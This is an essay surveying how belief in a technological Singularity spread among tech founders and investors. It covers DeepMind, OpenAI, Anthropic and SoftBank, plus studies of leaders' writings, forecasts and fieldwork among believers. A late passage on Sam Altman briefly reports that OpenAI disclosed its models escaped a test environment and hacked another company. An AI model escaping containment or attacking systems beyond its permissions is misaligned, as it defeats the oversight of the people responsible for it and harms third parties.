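The Extropians were discussing the Singularity well before investors put much money behind it. The philosopher Max More co-founded their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and in the 1990s the Extropy Institute ran a mailing list. The online encyclopedia doc.surf names Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among its members. By 1998 subscribers were arguing over Vinge's dates for the Singularity. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, an online debate edited by the economist Robin Hanson, lists everyone he invited to take part, including I. J. Good, Moravec, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, though some of them may never have replied.

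In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More recalls that his organisation came "before Silicon Valley gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement", so for this group, belief came before money. But readers of the mailing list went on to very different things. More ran a cryonics organisation, Hal Finney worked on Bitcoin, and the novelist Charles Stross used ideas from the list in his fiction. Nobody knows how many others read it for a month and unsubscribed. The archive contains only what people posted, so it does not show whether readers were more likely to build AI than similar people who had never heard of the list.

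In March 1999 some enthusiasts started a more practical list. Its announcement, archived as *LIST*, describes "Singularitarians" as people interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible", and rules out futuristic debate. The following year Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) says the institute's main goal was to develop a "friendly AI" with a mind at or above the human level.

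In 2006 Kurzweil and Peter Thiel started the annual Singularity Summit under the institute's auspices. The institute was about six years old by then, and Thiel had made his first fortune at PayPal before becoming a patron. The science writer John Horgan debated Kurzweil at the 2008 summit in San Jose. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) describes himself as the "token skeptic" before hundreds of true believers. He is unsympathetic to the idea, but the large audience suggests that it had spread beyond a mailing list. The audience is a poor guide to opinion in Silicon Valley, because people who found the Singularity silly had little reason to come.

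Corporate money came with Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started in 2008 to promote "exponential technologies" to companies. Pueyo lists its corporate founders as Genentech, Autodesk, Google, Cisco, Kauffman, Nokia and ePlanet Capital, but not the sums they gave. Their support is weak evidence that they believed in the Singularity, since a company may sponsor courses to meet start-ups or train its managers. In 2012 the university bought the Summit and the Singularity Institute's brand, and the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

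### DeepMind and the people who paid for it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, by which they meant a machine that could do anything the brain could. Hassabis spoke at that year's Singularity Summit (DeepMind, 2019). *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for a party at Thiel's house, where he planned to use chess to start a conversation.

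Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, soon became DeepMind's first major investor. Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*, reports that the fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind in December 2010. It also reports that another early backer, the angel investor David Gammon, made the founders pitch to his wife and three sons, the youngest in middle school, before the family voted to invest.

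The founders' belief clearly came before their money. McDowell (2026) quotes Hassabis recalling that when they pitched their plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, "people were quite confused. But we really meant it." He said this after sixteen very successful years, which may have affected his memory. Legg's blog posts forecasting AGI from around that time are better evidence, and they are still online.

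Even so, *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". He had spoken at their conference, met an investor through their best-known writer and shared their expectation of superhuman machines, but he thought of himself as a scientist. Historians who reconstruct a network from guest lists and introductions can easily mistake someone seeking funding for a convert.

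The investors' beliefs are harder to establish. Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was contrarian, according to the same review, but by late 2012 he considered it too expensive and too mainstream to invest in further. His Founders Fund then withdrew a promised $10 million from a $65 million round, and DeepMind came close to missing payroll. An investor who was sure that the company would soon transform the world would probably have provided the money. But the fund kept its existing shares. It held about 27 per cent of DeepMind at the sale to Google in January 2014, compared with 21 per cent for Hassabis, according to the company-register count in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*.

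Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is sometimes named with Thiel as an original funder of DeepMind. Tallinn corrected this in a reply to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, saying that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent. He was interested in the dangers of AI, and in 2012 he co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, with AI as its main topic.

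Musk was also rich before his first recorded fear of AI. Metz and colleagues report that around 2012 he told Hassabis over lunch at SpaceX that he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

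The belief here seems to have come from a conversation, although wealth came before belief, as the wealth explanation predicts. Hassabis sought out Thiel and Musk because they were rich. Believers who need money take their ideas to wealthy people, so wealth will often come before a belief that it did not cause.

### The quarrel with Page and the founding of OpenAI

In April 2026, Musk told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page, a co-founder of Google, meant someone who favours humans over future digital life-forms. Musk also testified that Page had said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity so long as AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

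Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place the quarrel between Page and Musk at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. In their account, Page predicted that people would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete, with the best winning. Musk replied that, if so, humanity was doomed. They disagreed about the outcome, but both assumed that superhuman machines were coming.

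If the party took place in July 2015, Musk has the order of events wrong. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins on 25 May, when Altman wrote to him that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, Altman wrote, he would rather Google did not get there first. On 24 June he sent Musk a plan for a lab to create "the first general AI", and Musk replied, "Agree on all". Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to Musk's 2013 birthday instead, which would make his story possible. Musk had publicly called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat in October 2014 and given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research in January 2015, so a quarrel with Page that July could not have started his fear of AI.

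Altman's first email contains all the reasoning that led to the company. He starts from the belief that the technology is inevitable and concludes that good people should build it before Google does. He wrote privately to one potential donor, when there was no company to promote. He was also asking that donor for help, so the email contains some salesmanship, but it matches the warning he had published in February.

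According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk wrote to Altman in November 2015 that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He offered his time and data from Tesla. He also urged the founders to announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

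The private budget was about a tenth of the public figure. In February 2016 Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million a year from other donors, for a total of $105 million. Musk eventually gave at least $38 million. The announcement was partly a performative expectation, because the founders wanted to look big enough to attract the researchers who would make the lab important. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no shares to sell, and its donors expected to lose money, so a desire for profit explains little about this stage.

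The founders were no calmer in their private emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He guessed that its chance of building what he called "a deep mind" would pass 10 per cent within two or three years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that existing systems were doing "pretty badly" with language. Musk, the rich patron, was more confident than Sutskever, the engineer, which fits the wealth explanation, but this is only one exchange. Sutskever still took the prospect of AI seriously. A month earlier he had argued that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI, partly in case of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities.

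Even people who worked with Altman every day found his motives hard to read, so an outsider is unlikely to determine them from emails. In a letter written during a struggle over control in September 2017, Sutskever and his fellow co-founder Greg Brockman asked him whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and what it had to do with his political ambitions. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the letter, which also said that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement.

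Litigants also choose which documents the public sees. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal. A complete, dated exchange is harder to distort than a diary extract, but neither side had any reason to publish routine messages that didn't mention AGI. The jury's 2026 verdict for OpenAI, which Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), did not settle what either man believed.

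By August 2018, OpenAI needed investors. In its draft terms, it warned them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know what role money would play "in a post-AGI world". Altman told Musk that he did not plan to take equity, but might want some if the company turned out to be building something valuable other than AGI. The belief had now reached investors as a risk warning in a contract, which they could sign without sharing the belief. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, had ordinary commercial reasons to want better AI for its cloud business.

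### Anthropic

That deal helped lead to the founding of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had ties to effective altruism, led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a language model that many researchers thought might be a path to AGI. He felt Microsoft's investment was taking the lab in too commercial a direction. Metz and colleagues report that he and others asked the board to push Altman out, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists founded Anthropic, intending to build AI under very tight controls.

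The founders' belief clearly came before Anthropic's money, but its source is less clear. Amodei belonged to a community that took superintelligence seriously, and he was also watching a model improve quickly in his own lab. Either could explain his belief. Anthropic's founders have not sued each other, so historians have no comparable collection of founding emails to help separate the two explanations.

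Anthropic's first investors came from the same circles. Tallinn led the $124 million round that the company announced in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major effective altruist donor, took part. In 2015, Altman had proposed Moskovitz as one of five people to govern OpenAI. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic and Google $2 billion in 2023. At DeepMind and OpenAI, too, people with a strong interest in superintelligence had paid for the early years, and large technology companies had paid for the computers.

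### Masayoshi Son

Son, the founder of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, does not appear to have got the idea from these circles. In June 2010, he presented a thirty-year vision for his company and predicted that by 2018 a single chip would hold more transistors than the brain has cells. In February 2017, he told a trade fair in Barcelona that the Singularity would come within thirty years and that this was why he was in a hurry to raise money. He was then raising the Vision Fund, which collected nearly $100 billion. At SoftBank's annual meeting in June 2024, he said he had been born to bring about artificial superintelligence.

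Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) cites that meeting to support its claim that "ideologies and even eschatologies" drive many leading actors. Son's record fits several explanations. He was a billionaire long before 2010, which is consistent with the wealth explanation, although he may have held the belief for years before he put it in a presentation. He made his 2017 forecast during a fundraising campaign, but he had made a similar one in 2010, so he did not invent it for the fund's investors. The belief also did little to help him choose investments. In early 2019 the Vision Fund sold its entire stake in Nvidia, whose chips later powered the AI boom.

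### Investors who did not need the belief

Large companies were bidding for AI talent well before most of their leaders talked about superintelligence. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students built a neural network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy, then put themselves up for auction. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese internet company Baidu and DeepMind bid. DeepMind, the only bidder whose purpose was to build AGI, quickly dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Image recognition is useful to search engines and photo services whether or not a Singularity is coming.

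Facebook, now Meta, is the clearest counterexample. Mark Zuckerberg offered DeepMind's founders more money than Google did, but would not accept their conditions of a ban on military use and an independent ethics board. Hassabis also turned him down, according to *Book review*, because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. While Zuckerberg was dismissing fears of an AI takeover, his company was paying researchers more than the believers at OpenAI were. In a February 2016 email, Brockman wrote that Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. OpenAI was offering new recruits $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus. Meta built one of the world's leading AI laboratories years before it hired Alexandr Wang, who expects superintelligence soon.

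In January 2015 Bill Gates said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", but when Altman and Brockman visited him in 2022, he doubted that large language models could work. He said he would stay skeptical until one could pass an advanced school biology exam. Five months later they returned with GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right, and Gates changed his mind.

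Gates's doubts are on record because he was famous and OpenAI succeeded. The venture capitalists whom Hassabis confused in 2010 left far fewer records, as did the investors who turned down AGI start-ups that later failed. A history written from the files of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic will therefore make the belief look more useful for building a great company than it may have been.

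## Studies of what technology leaders say and write

Founding emails are public for only a few companies, but many technology leaders have published tweets, essays, and letters about their charities. Researchers can use these to compare leaders with one another, with other rich people and with the general public. Their weakness as evidence is that the leaders knew the public would read them.

### Counting words

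For *A class for itself?* (2021), Brockmann, Drews and Torpey approached the 100 richest people in technology but got only one interview, so they studied what these people had put online. Their list, taken from Forbes in August 2017, contained 94 men and 6 women. Half of the 100 were American, and the average age was 54. Thirty had verified English-language Twitter accounts, from which the researchers collected 49,790 tweets. They collected the same number of tweets from a random sample of American users. Software then counted words from prepared lists, ignoring grammar and context.

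Brockmann and colleagues wanted to know whether the elite sees the world as a meritocracy, in which talent and effort earn people their positions. They compiled a list of merit words from a thesaurus and found them in 4,633 of the elite's tweets, compared with 2,267 of the ordinary users'. A standard list of achievement words gave a similar result, with 19,431 uses by the elite and 9,439 by ordinary users. The researchers concluded that the elite has a distinctly meritocratic view of the world.

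The merit list is crude. It includes "plus", "edge", "account" and every word that begins with "great", so a chief executive who congratulates a great team would count as tweeting about merit. "Great" was one of the two most common words in the elite's tweets. The achievement list is a useful check, but executives talk about achievement as part of their job.

Publicists may also have written some of the tweets. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis with tweets from billionaires outside technology, who can also afford publicists, and still found systematic differences. Publicists are therefore less likely to explain the whole result, although a software company's publicist may write differently from a property developer's.

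The phrase "a class for itself" comes from Marx and means a class whose members are aware of what they share. The main evidence for applying it here is that software could tell the elite's tweets from ordinary ones about 84 per cent of the time. But the topics and emotions the researchers chose to study explained only 5 per cent of the variation between the two groups. The software did better because it could use every word, including "airbnb", "tesla" and "salesforce", and a company's name can help identify a billionaire's tweets without showing what the billionaire believes. The researchers also split the tweets at random, so they tested the software on tweets by the same 30 people whose tweets it had learned from.

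Brockmann and colleagues' finding about democracy rests on a mistake. In the tech elite's tweets, words about power tended to appear with words about money (a correlation of 0.21) and with words about democracy (0.11), but money and democracy were almost unrelated (0.01). They call this pattern logically inconsistent, but when the first two correlations are that weak, the third could lie anywhere from about −0.95 to 0.99. Surveys that ask founders about policy are better evidence of their politics.

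The results on religion bear more directly on why leaders expect a transformation. Seventeen people on the list had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth, and had written letters explaining why. About two words in every thousand in their letters were religious, compared with four in the letters of other signatories. The researchers also examined the websites of 60 charitable foundations set up by people on the list and found no religious words in the mission statements of the youngest group of founders.

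This finding counts against the idea that technology leaders are unusually pious. It is only weak evidence against the theory that they have lost a religion but kept its hope of rescue, since such people would probably avoid religious words too. Someone could write about living forever inside a computer without using any. The letters were also about charity, mainly education and social causes.

The study measured a general worldview, not belief in a Singularity. None of its word lists covered AI or the Singularity, and the researchers finished collecting tweets in March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. The elite did write about the future more positively than ordinary users, whose tweets about it often concerned the current "season", Jesus or Donald Trump. But a person can be optimistic about the future without expecting a sudden break in history.

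### Scoring essays sentence by sentence

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, read far fewer texts and paid attention to context. The "doctrine" is an excessive, often uncritical trust in technology as the best way to solve complex social problems. Pérez-Urbina defined an AI executive elite of 19 company executives and venture capital partners, and searched for blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters they had published since 2017. From 32 texts he kept 14, two each by the seven people who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Pichai, Suleyman and the venture capitalists Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Musk and Hassabis had published nothing eligible, because the rules excluded tweets and most interviews.

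Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences with codes. Twelve codes mark ways of expressing the doctrine, matching codes mark sentences that contradict it, and ten more mark ways of responding to concerns about AI. He codes his sample sentence, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind," as "progress driver" because it describes technology as driving progress, and as "utopian future" because it predicts prosperity for everyone.

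The next step is to turn the codes into numbers. He divides the count for each code by the length of the text and multiplies by 1,000, so in a 2,000-word essay one sentence counts as 0.5 for each of its codes. Both of these codes carry a weight of 2, so each contributes 1 point, and the sentence adds 2 points to the essay's total for the doctrine (PRO). Sentences against the doctrine add to a second total (ANTI). Two scores follow:

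Adherence = PRO − ANTI

Balance = min(PRO, ANTI) / (PRO + ANTI)

An essay with a PRO total of 10 and an ANTI total of 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. Balance runs from 0, for a completely one-sided text, to 0.5, for an even one.

The scores depend heavily on the weights. A sentence acknowledging a risk has a weight of 1, so in the same essay it adds only 0.5 to the ANTI total. An author would have to acknowledge four risks to cancel out the sample sentence. Pérez-Urbina argues, reasonably, that core tenets deserve more weight than milder statements. He presents the scores as a guide to which texts need closer reading, and warns against treating them as objective measures of what anyone believes.

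He found that the texts varied widely, though the average one leaned moderately towards the doctrine. Andreessen's two essays were among the most one-sided in its favour, and Khosla's 2017 essay was close to neutral. Amodei's prepared remarks on safety for a British government summit in 2023 were at the other extreme. These results make it hard to speak of a single Silicon Valley ideology, but they don't reliably show who expects a Singularity. Andreessen, one of the highest scorers, doesn't expect one if Brennan is right about him, while Amodei, one of the lowest, has very short timelines.

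Pérez-Urbina also reports that the elite polarised after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The most extreme scores in both directions date from late 2023 or later, and five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. He suggests that technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and rivalry with China encouraged bolder claims, and that some leaders were reacting against the safety warnings of early 2023.

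The sample is too small to show this. Ten of the 14 texts date from after ChatGPT's release, so most of the extremes would probably fall in that period anyway. Only Pichai and Khosla have one text from before the release and one from after. Andreessen and Amodei, who account for much of the polarisation, have no earlier texts in the sample and may have disagreed just as sharply in 2019.

A change in score may also reflect a change of genre, because Pérez-Urbina preferred to pair different kinds of writing by the same author. Pichai's 2020 text was a newspaper article about why AI needs regulation, and his 2025 text was a company blog post about a summit that promoted AI. Altman's score went from moderate to extreme within two months in 2024, between an article for *The Washington Post* and an essay on his own website. His worldview is unlikely to have changed that quickly, and Pérez-Urbina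 cautions that such differences may come from the audience and the occasion.

His findings about how leaders argue are better supported, because they hold for most of the texts. In ten of the 14, the author both promised a near-utopian future and described technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the author acknowledged risks but then justified them or offered a remedy that favoured technology. The exception, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged no risks.

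Pérez-Urbina calls himself a "concerned techno-optimist", says he wrote his paper against the doctrine, and compares the doctrine to a contagion. The scoring scheme reflects this attitude, since a claim that technology drives progress gets the same score whether it is true or false. Using the scores to explain why leaders are mistaken therefore assumes that they are mistaken.

### When analysts read the same essay differently

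*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares only two texts, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published within weeks of each other in autumn 2024. Altman's reads like prophecy and is about a thousand words long, while Amodei's is full of qualifications and about ten times longer. But Barkett argues that Altman and Amodei make the same four moves. They distance themselves from hype before making enormous predictions, present AGI as the next step in history, concede risks without changing their conclusions, and describe a future that seems to need their companies.

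Amodei's essay is the best example. He says he is often "turned off" by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He then predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, and discusses doubling the human lifespan. Barkett concludes that heading leading AI companies shaped what the two competitors wrote, because they wrote in the same way despite their very different temperaments.

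That conclusion needs a comparison with people in other positions. If a retired engineer or a cancer researcher who was hopeful about AI made the same moves, running an AI company could not be the explanation. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may have contributed, and that reading the essays as signals to investors is "not wrong" but incomplete. The first move he describes is also hard to test, because it is difficult to imagine a hopeful essay by an AI executive that he would classify differently. He treats both Amodei's long disclaimer and a single sentence by Altman about risk as ways of gaining authority.

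Pérez-Urbina read *Machines of Loving Grace* more kindly, classing it as "benign techno-optimism", which tempers great hopes with non-technological solutions and with doubt that technology inevitably brings progress. Barkett found inevitability in the same essay. The two could both be right, since AGI might be inevitable even if its benefits are not, which is roughly Amodei's stated view. But the passage that Barkett considers the most direct statement of inevitability, where Amodei writes "this is where humanity was already headed", is about democracy and the rule of law, not the arrival of AGI.

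Other scholars have studied what leaders say they read. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan point out that many of them admire Iain M. Banks, a socialist novelist whose Culture books describe an abundant society run by mostly benevolent superintelligent machines. Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. Hassabis called the series the best picture of a future after AGI, and Amodei discusses one of the novels at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*. The evidence that Altman admires Banks is weaker and comes mainly from commentators who compare OpenAI's vision with the books.

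The novels may have given these men a shared picture of a good outcome, but reading them does not seem enough to produce the rest of the belief. Zuckerberg chose one for his public reading list in 2015, and a year later he called fears of an AI takeover hysterical. Boucher and McAvan are much more hostile to their subjects than Pérez-Urbina is. They write of the "genocidal implications" of longtermist arithmetic, in which vast numbers of future digital minds outweigh everyone now alive. They attribute this thinking to the industry's ideology as a whole, but few of the leaders they discuss endorse that arithmetic in the quoted passages.

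### Do forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes?

The dates people predict can be used to test the religious explanation. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed a strict version of it, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive in the last years of their own lives. The computer scientist Pattie Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, she found that the dates matched the forecasters' seventieth birthdays, but nobody kept the data.

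*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 95 predictions with dates, going back to 1950. For 55 of them, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die, and they compared that year with the predicted arrival of AI. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

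AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, later used an edited version of the same data to compare forecasters' ages with how many years away they thought AI was. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would say 50 years and a 60-year-old would say 20, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

Both tests count against the law, but the religious explanation requires only that people expect rescue before they die. A 30-year-old who expects AI in 20 years would be saved decades before dying, which fits that explanation but counts against the law in Armstrong and Sotala's test. If forecasters of every age said "20 years", the correlation with age would be zero, and most of them could still hope to see it. Human-level AI also would not necessarily save anyone from dying. AI Impacts thinks the law might still hold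 for mind uploading or the Singularity, and reports that Kelly found many people in his own small search who expected the Singularity within their lifetimes.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old joke, that AI is always about 20 years away. Roughly a third of the predictions they labelled as expert placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, and the non-expert predictions were similar. But Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded how a forecaster reached a prediction, not whether the forecaster was an expert, so Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which does not affect the lifetime test.

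Armstrong then classified the forecasters more carefully. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. The samples are small, but the results fit a selection effect, since people who expect AGI within their careers have more reason to work on it.

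Later reviews have mostly repeated the original findings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper, cites the failure of the lifetime law, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 15-to-25-year pattern but notes that the data are limited. Neither tests these findings on today's technology leaders, whose predicted dates are often much less than 15 years away.

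### Sam Altman from 2015 to 2026

Altman's views are useful to follow over time because he warned about superhuman AI in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, and has talked about the subject ever since. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that he said in early 2024 that AGI would be a reality "in 5 years, give or take". In *The Intelligence Age*, published that September, he conceded that the story would not be entirely positive but called the upside "tremendous".

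In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights" and thought 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. The first prediction came true in November 2026, when Levent Alpoge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Altman also suggested that the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways, because people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

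By July 2026 he was saying, "We're now, like, in the singularity", and calling it "hugely positive". He had a reason to sound reassuring, since ABC News noted that OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. In December he again placed the Singularity in the near future. He wanted AI companies to agree on common limits to self-improvement, Stanciuc reports, and he told the same podcast that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029, the year his early 2024 forecast had pointed to. He did not expect the limits to last forever, Sanders adds, because he thought people would get smarter too.

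Altman has consistently expected superhuman machines, and has come to expect them sooner as AI has improved. His public view of the outcome has changed much more, from alarm to enthusiasm and partly back again. This is some evidence that his forecast and his view of the outcome are separate beliefs. It is less useful for judging whether he adjusts his forecasts to raise money. If he did, we would expect bold claims before a funding round. His June 2025 essay came two months after the round of up to $40 billion that Belsunces Gonçalves describes, but OpenAI raises money so often that it is rarely far from its next round.

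A few quotations can also make Altman look more consistent than he is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his 2015 warning, without its date, as evidence that the leaders of AI companies understand the danger. Five months before the paper appeared, Altman had written that the takeoff was under way and that, so far, it was much less weird than it seemed it should be.

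## Interviews and fieldwork among believers

Very rich people rarely let researchers spend time with them. Only one of the 100 richest people in technology agreed to an interview with Brockmann and colleagues. Most fieldwork on belief in the Singularity therefore describes people who were easier to reach: university roboticists, people who hope never to die, activists, and employees of AI companies. Few of them can decide what a company builds or when it releases a model.

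Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer who calls her work an anthropology of disruption, thinks the beliefs of a handful of people matter a great deal. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, she pointed out that Anthropic could make money by selling to Chinese companies but refuses to because of Amodei's convictions about authoritarian governments. If she is right, the people whose beliefs have the largest effects are the ones researchers know least about.

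### Roboticists and immortalists

Robert Geraci followed his article on apocalyptic AI with fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Hans Moravec had worked. He interviewed roboticists there and also studied users of the virtual world Second Life. In his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, he reported that most of the roboticists gave little thought to the predictions of Moravec and Kurzweil. He argued that promises of salvation helped popular science writers win prestige and support for research. Working in robotics evidently did not by itself lead people to expect a Singularity, though the robots of that period gave them little reason to.

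The anthropologist Abou Farman studied Americans who were trying to escape death through cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), research on ageing, or AI. He described the Singularity movement in *The Intelligent Universe* (2010), an article for the magazine *Maisonneuve*. In his dissertation, *Secular immortal* (Farman Farmaian, 2012), he defined immortalism as an active commitment to using technology to overcome the limits that end a person's biological life. He also studied funeral homes, insurance companies and lawyers, who help define when a life is over.

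Farman published *On Not Dying* in 2020. According to Public Books' *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?*, he found that his subjects' hopes rest on the idea that everything, including the mind, is information. If a person is a pattern of information in a brain, someone whose frozen brain preserves the pattern is not quite dead, and copying the pattern into a computer would keep that person alive. Many transhumanists extend the idea to the universe, expecting intelligence to spread until whole planets become computers, and they hope to take part. This gives them a purpose they cannot find in ordinary science, which describes a universe billions of years old in which a human life is very short and serves no end.

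Farman denies that transhumanism is religion in disguise. The transhumanists he studied distrust religion, and he thinks they came to their hopes through materialism. Secular thinkers had declared the old religious questions closed, and transhumanists took them up again. Geraci, by contrast, traces similar hopes to Christian theology.

Many of the ideas Anya Bernstein encountered during her fieldwork in Russia go back to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century librarian who combined Orthodox Christianity with a plan to use science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived. Public Books describes the Russians she studied as more openly spiritual and collectivist than the Americans Farman studied, who lean towards libertarian individualism. Local tradition seems to influence what people want from the future, but neither ethnography shows whether it affects how soon they expect that future to arrive.

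Farman's book also contains less about daily life than a reader might expect. Langford observes in *Biopolitics In Extremis* that Farman's informants appear mostly as representatives of intellectual positions. The book is therefore better at explaining how their ideas fit together than why one person signs up to be frozen and a neighbour with the same education does not.

Very few believers worship AI. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded a church called Way of the Future in California in 2015 to help bring about a godhead based on AI. He closed it in 2021 and gave its funds, about $170,000, to a civil rights charity. The sum had not changed since 2017, so the church was probably not attracting many donations. Levandowski reopened it in 2023 and said that a couple of thousand people wanted a spiritual connection with AI. Some commentators have wondered whether the church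 was a parody or a way to avoid tax. Even if it was sincere, it is weak evidence about transhumanists who distrust religion, or about engineers who expect superintelligence because they have watched their models improve.

### The AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies how ideas about AI spread, first noticed the AI safety community as a graduate student at Berkeley. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she told Hendrix (2024) that its members were tightly clustered and well placed to have influence, but not yet mainstream. She and her colleagues began their study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was spending heavily on the community's causes. His exchange soon went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

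*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed and colleagues, examines four activities of the AI safety community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper calls this group an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the 2024 study as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and competitions. Ahmed's interviews with people who try to align AI with human values belong to a separate project, and she was still presenting its findings as preliminary in May 2025, according to the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). The 2024 paper is therefore better evidence of what the community does than of what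 its members privately think.

The main finding is that recruitment and research reinforce each other. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends her free time reading safety papers that other members post. Eventually she realises that the people who shaped her career are also shaping how journalists and governments think about AI.

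Ahmed openly criticizes this influence. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she worries that journalists on philanthropist-funded fellowships may be "laundering that ideology" through major newsrooms. But cancer researchers also read the same journals as one another, recruit students and compete for prizes, and none of this is a reason to doubt their findings.

### How people learn the belief and keep it

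Reading groups are a common introduction to these ideas. *Superintelligence* is a demanding book, and a busy student may not finish it. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post by a member of the AI safety community, warns that group members may skim the readings and believe the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some may notice that they are confused and believe the conclusions anyway.

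People outside the community often do not know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

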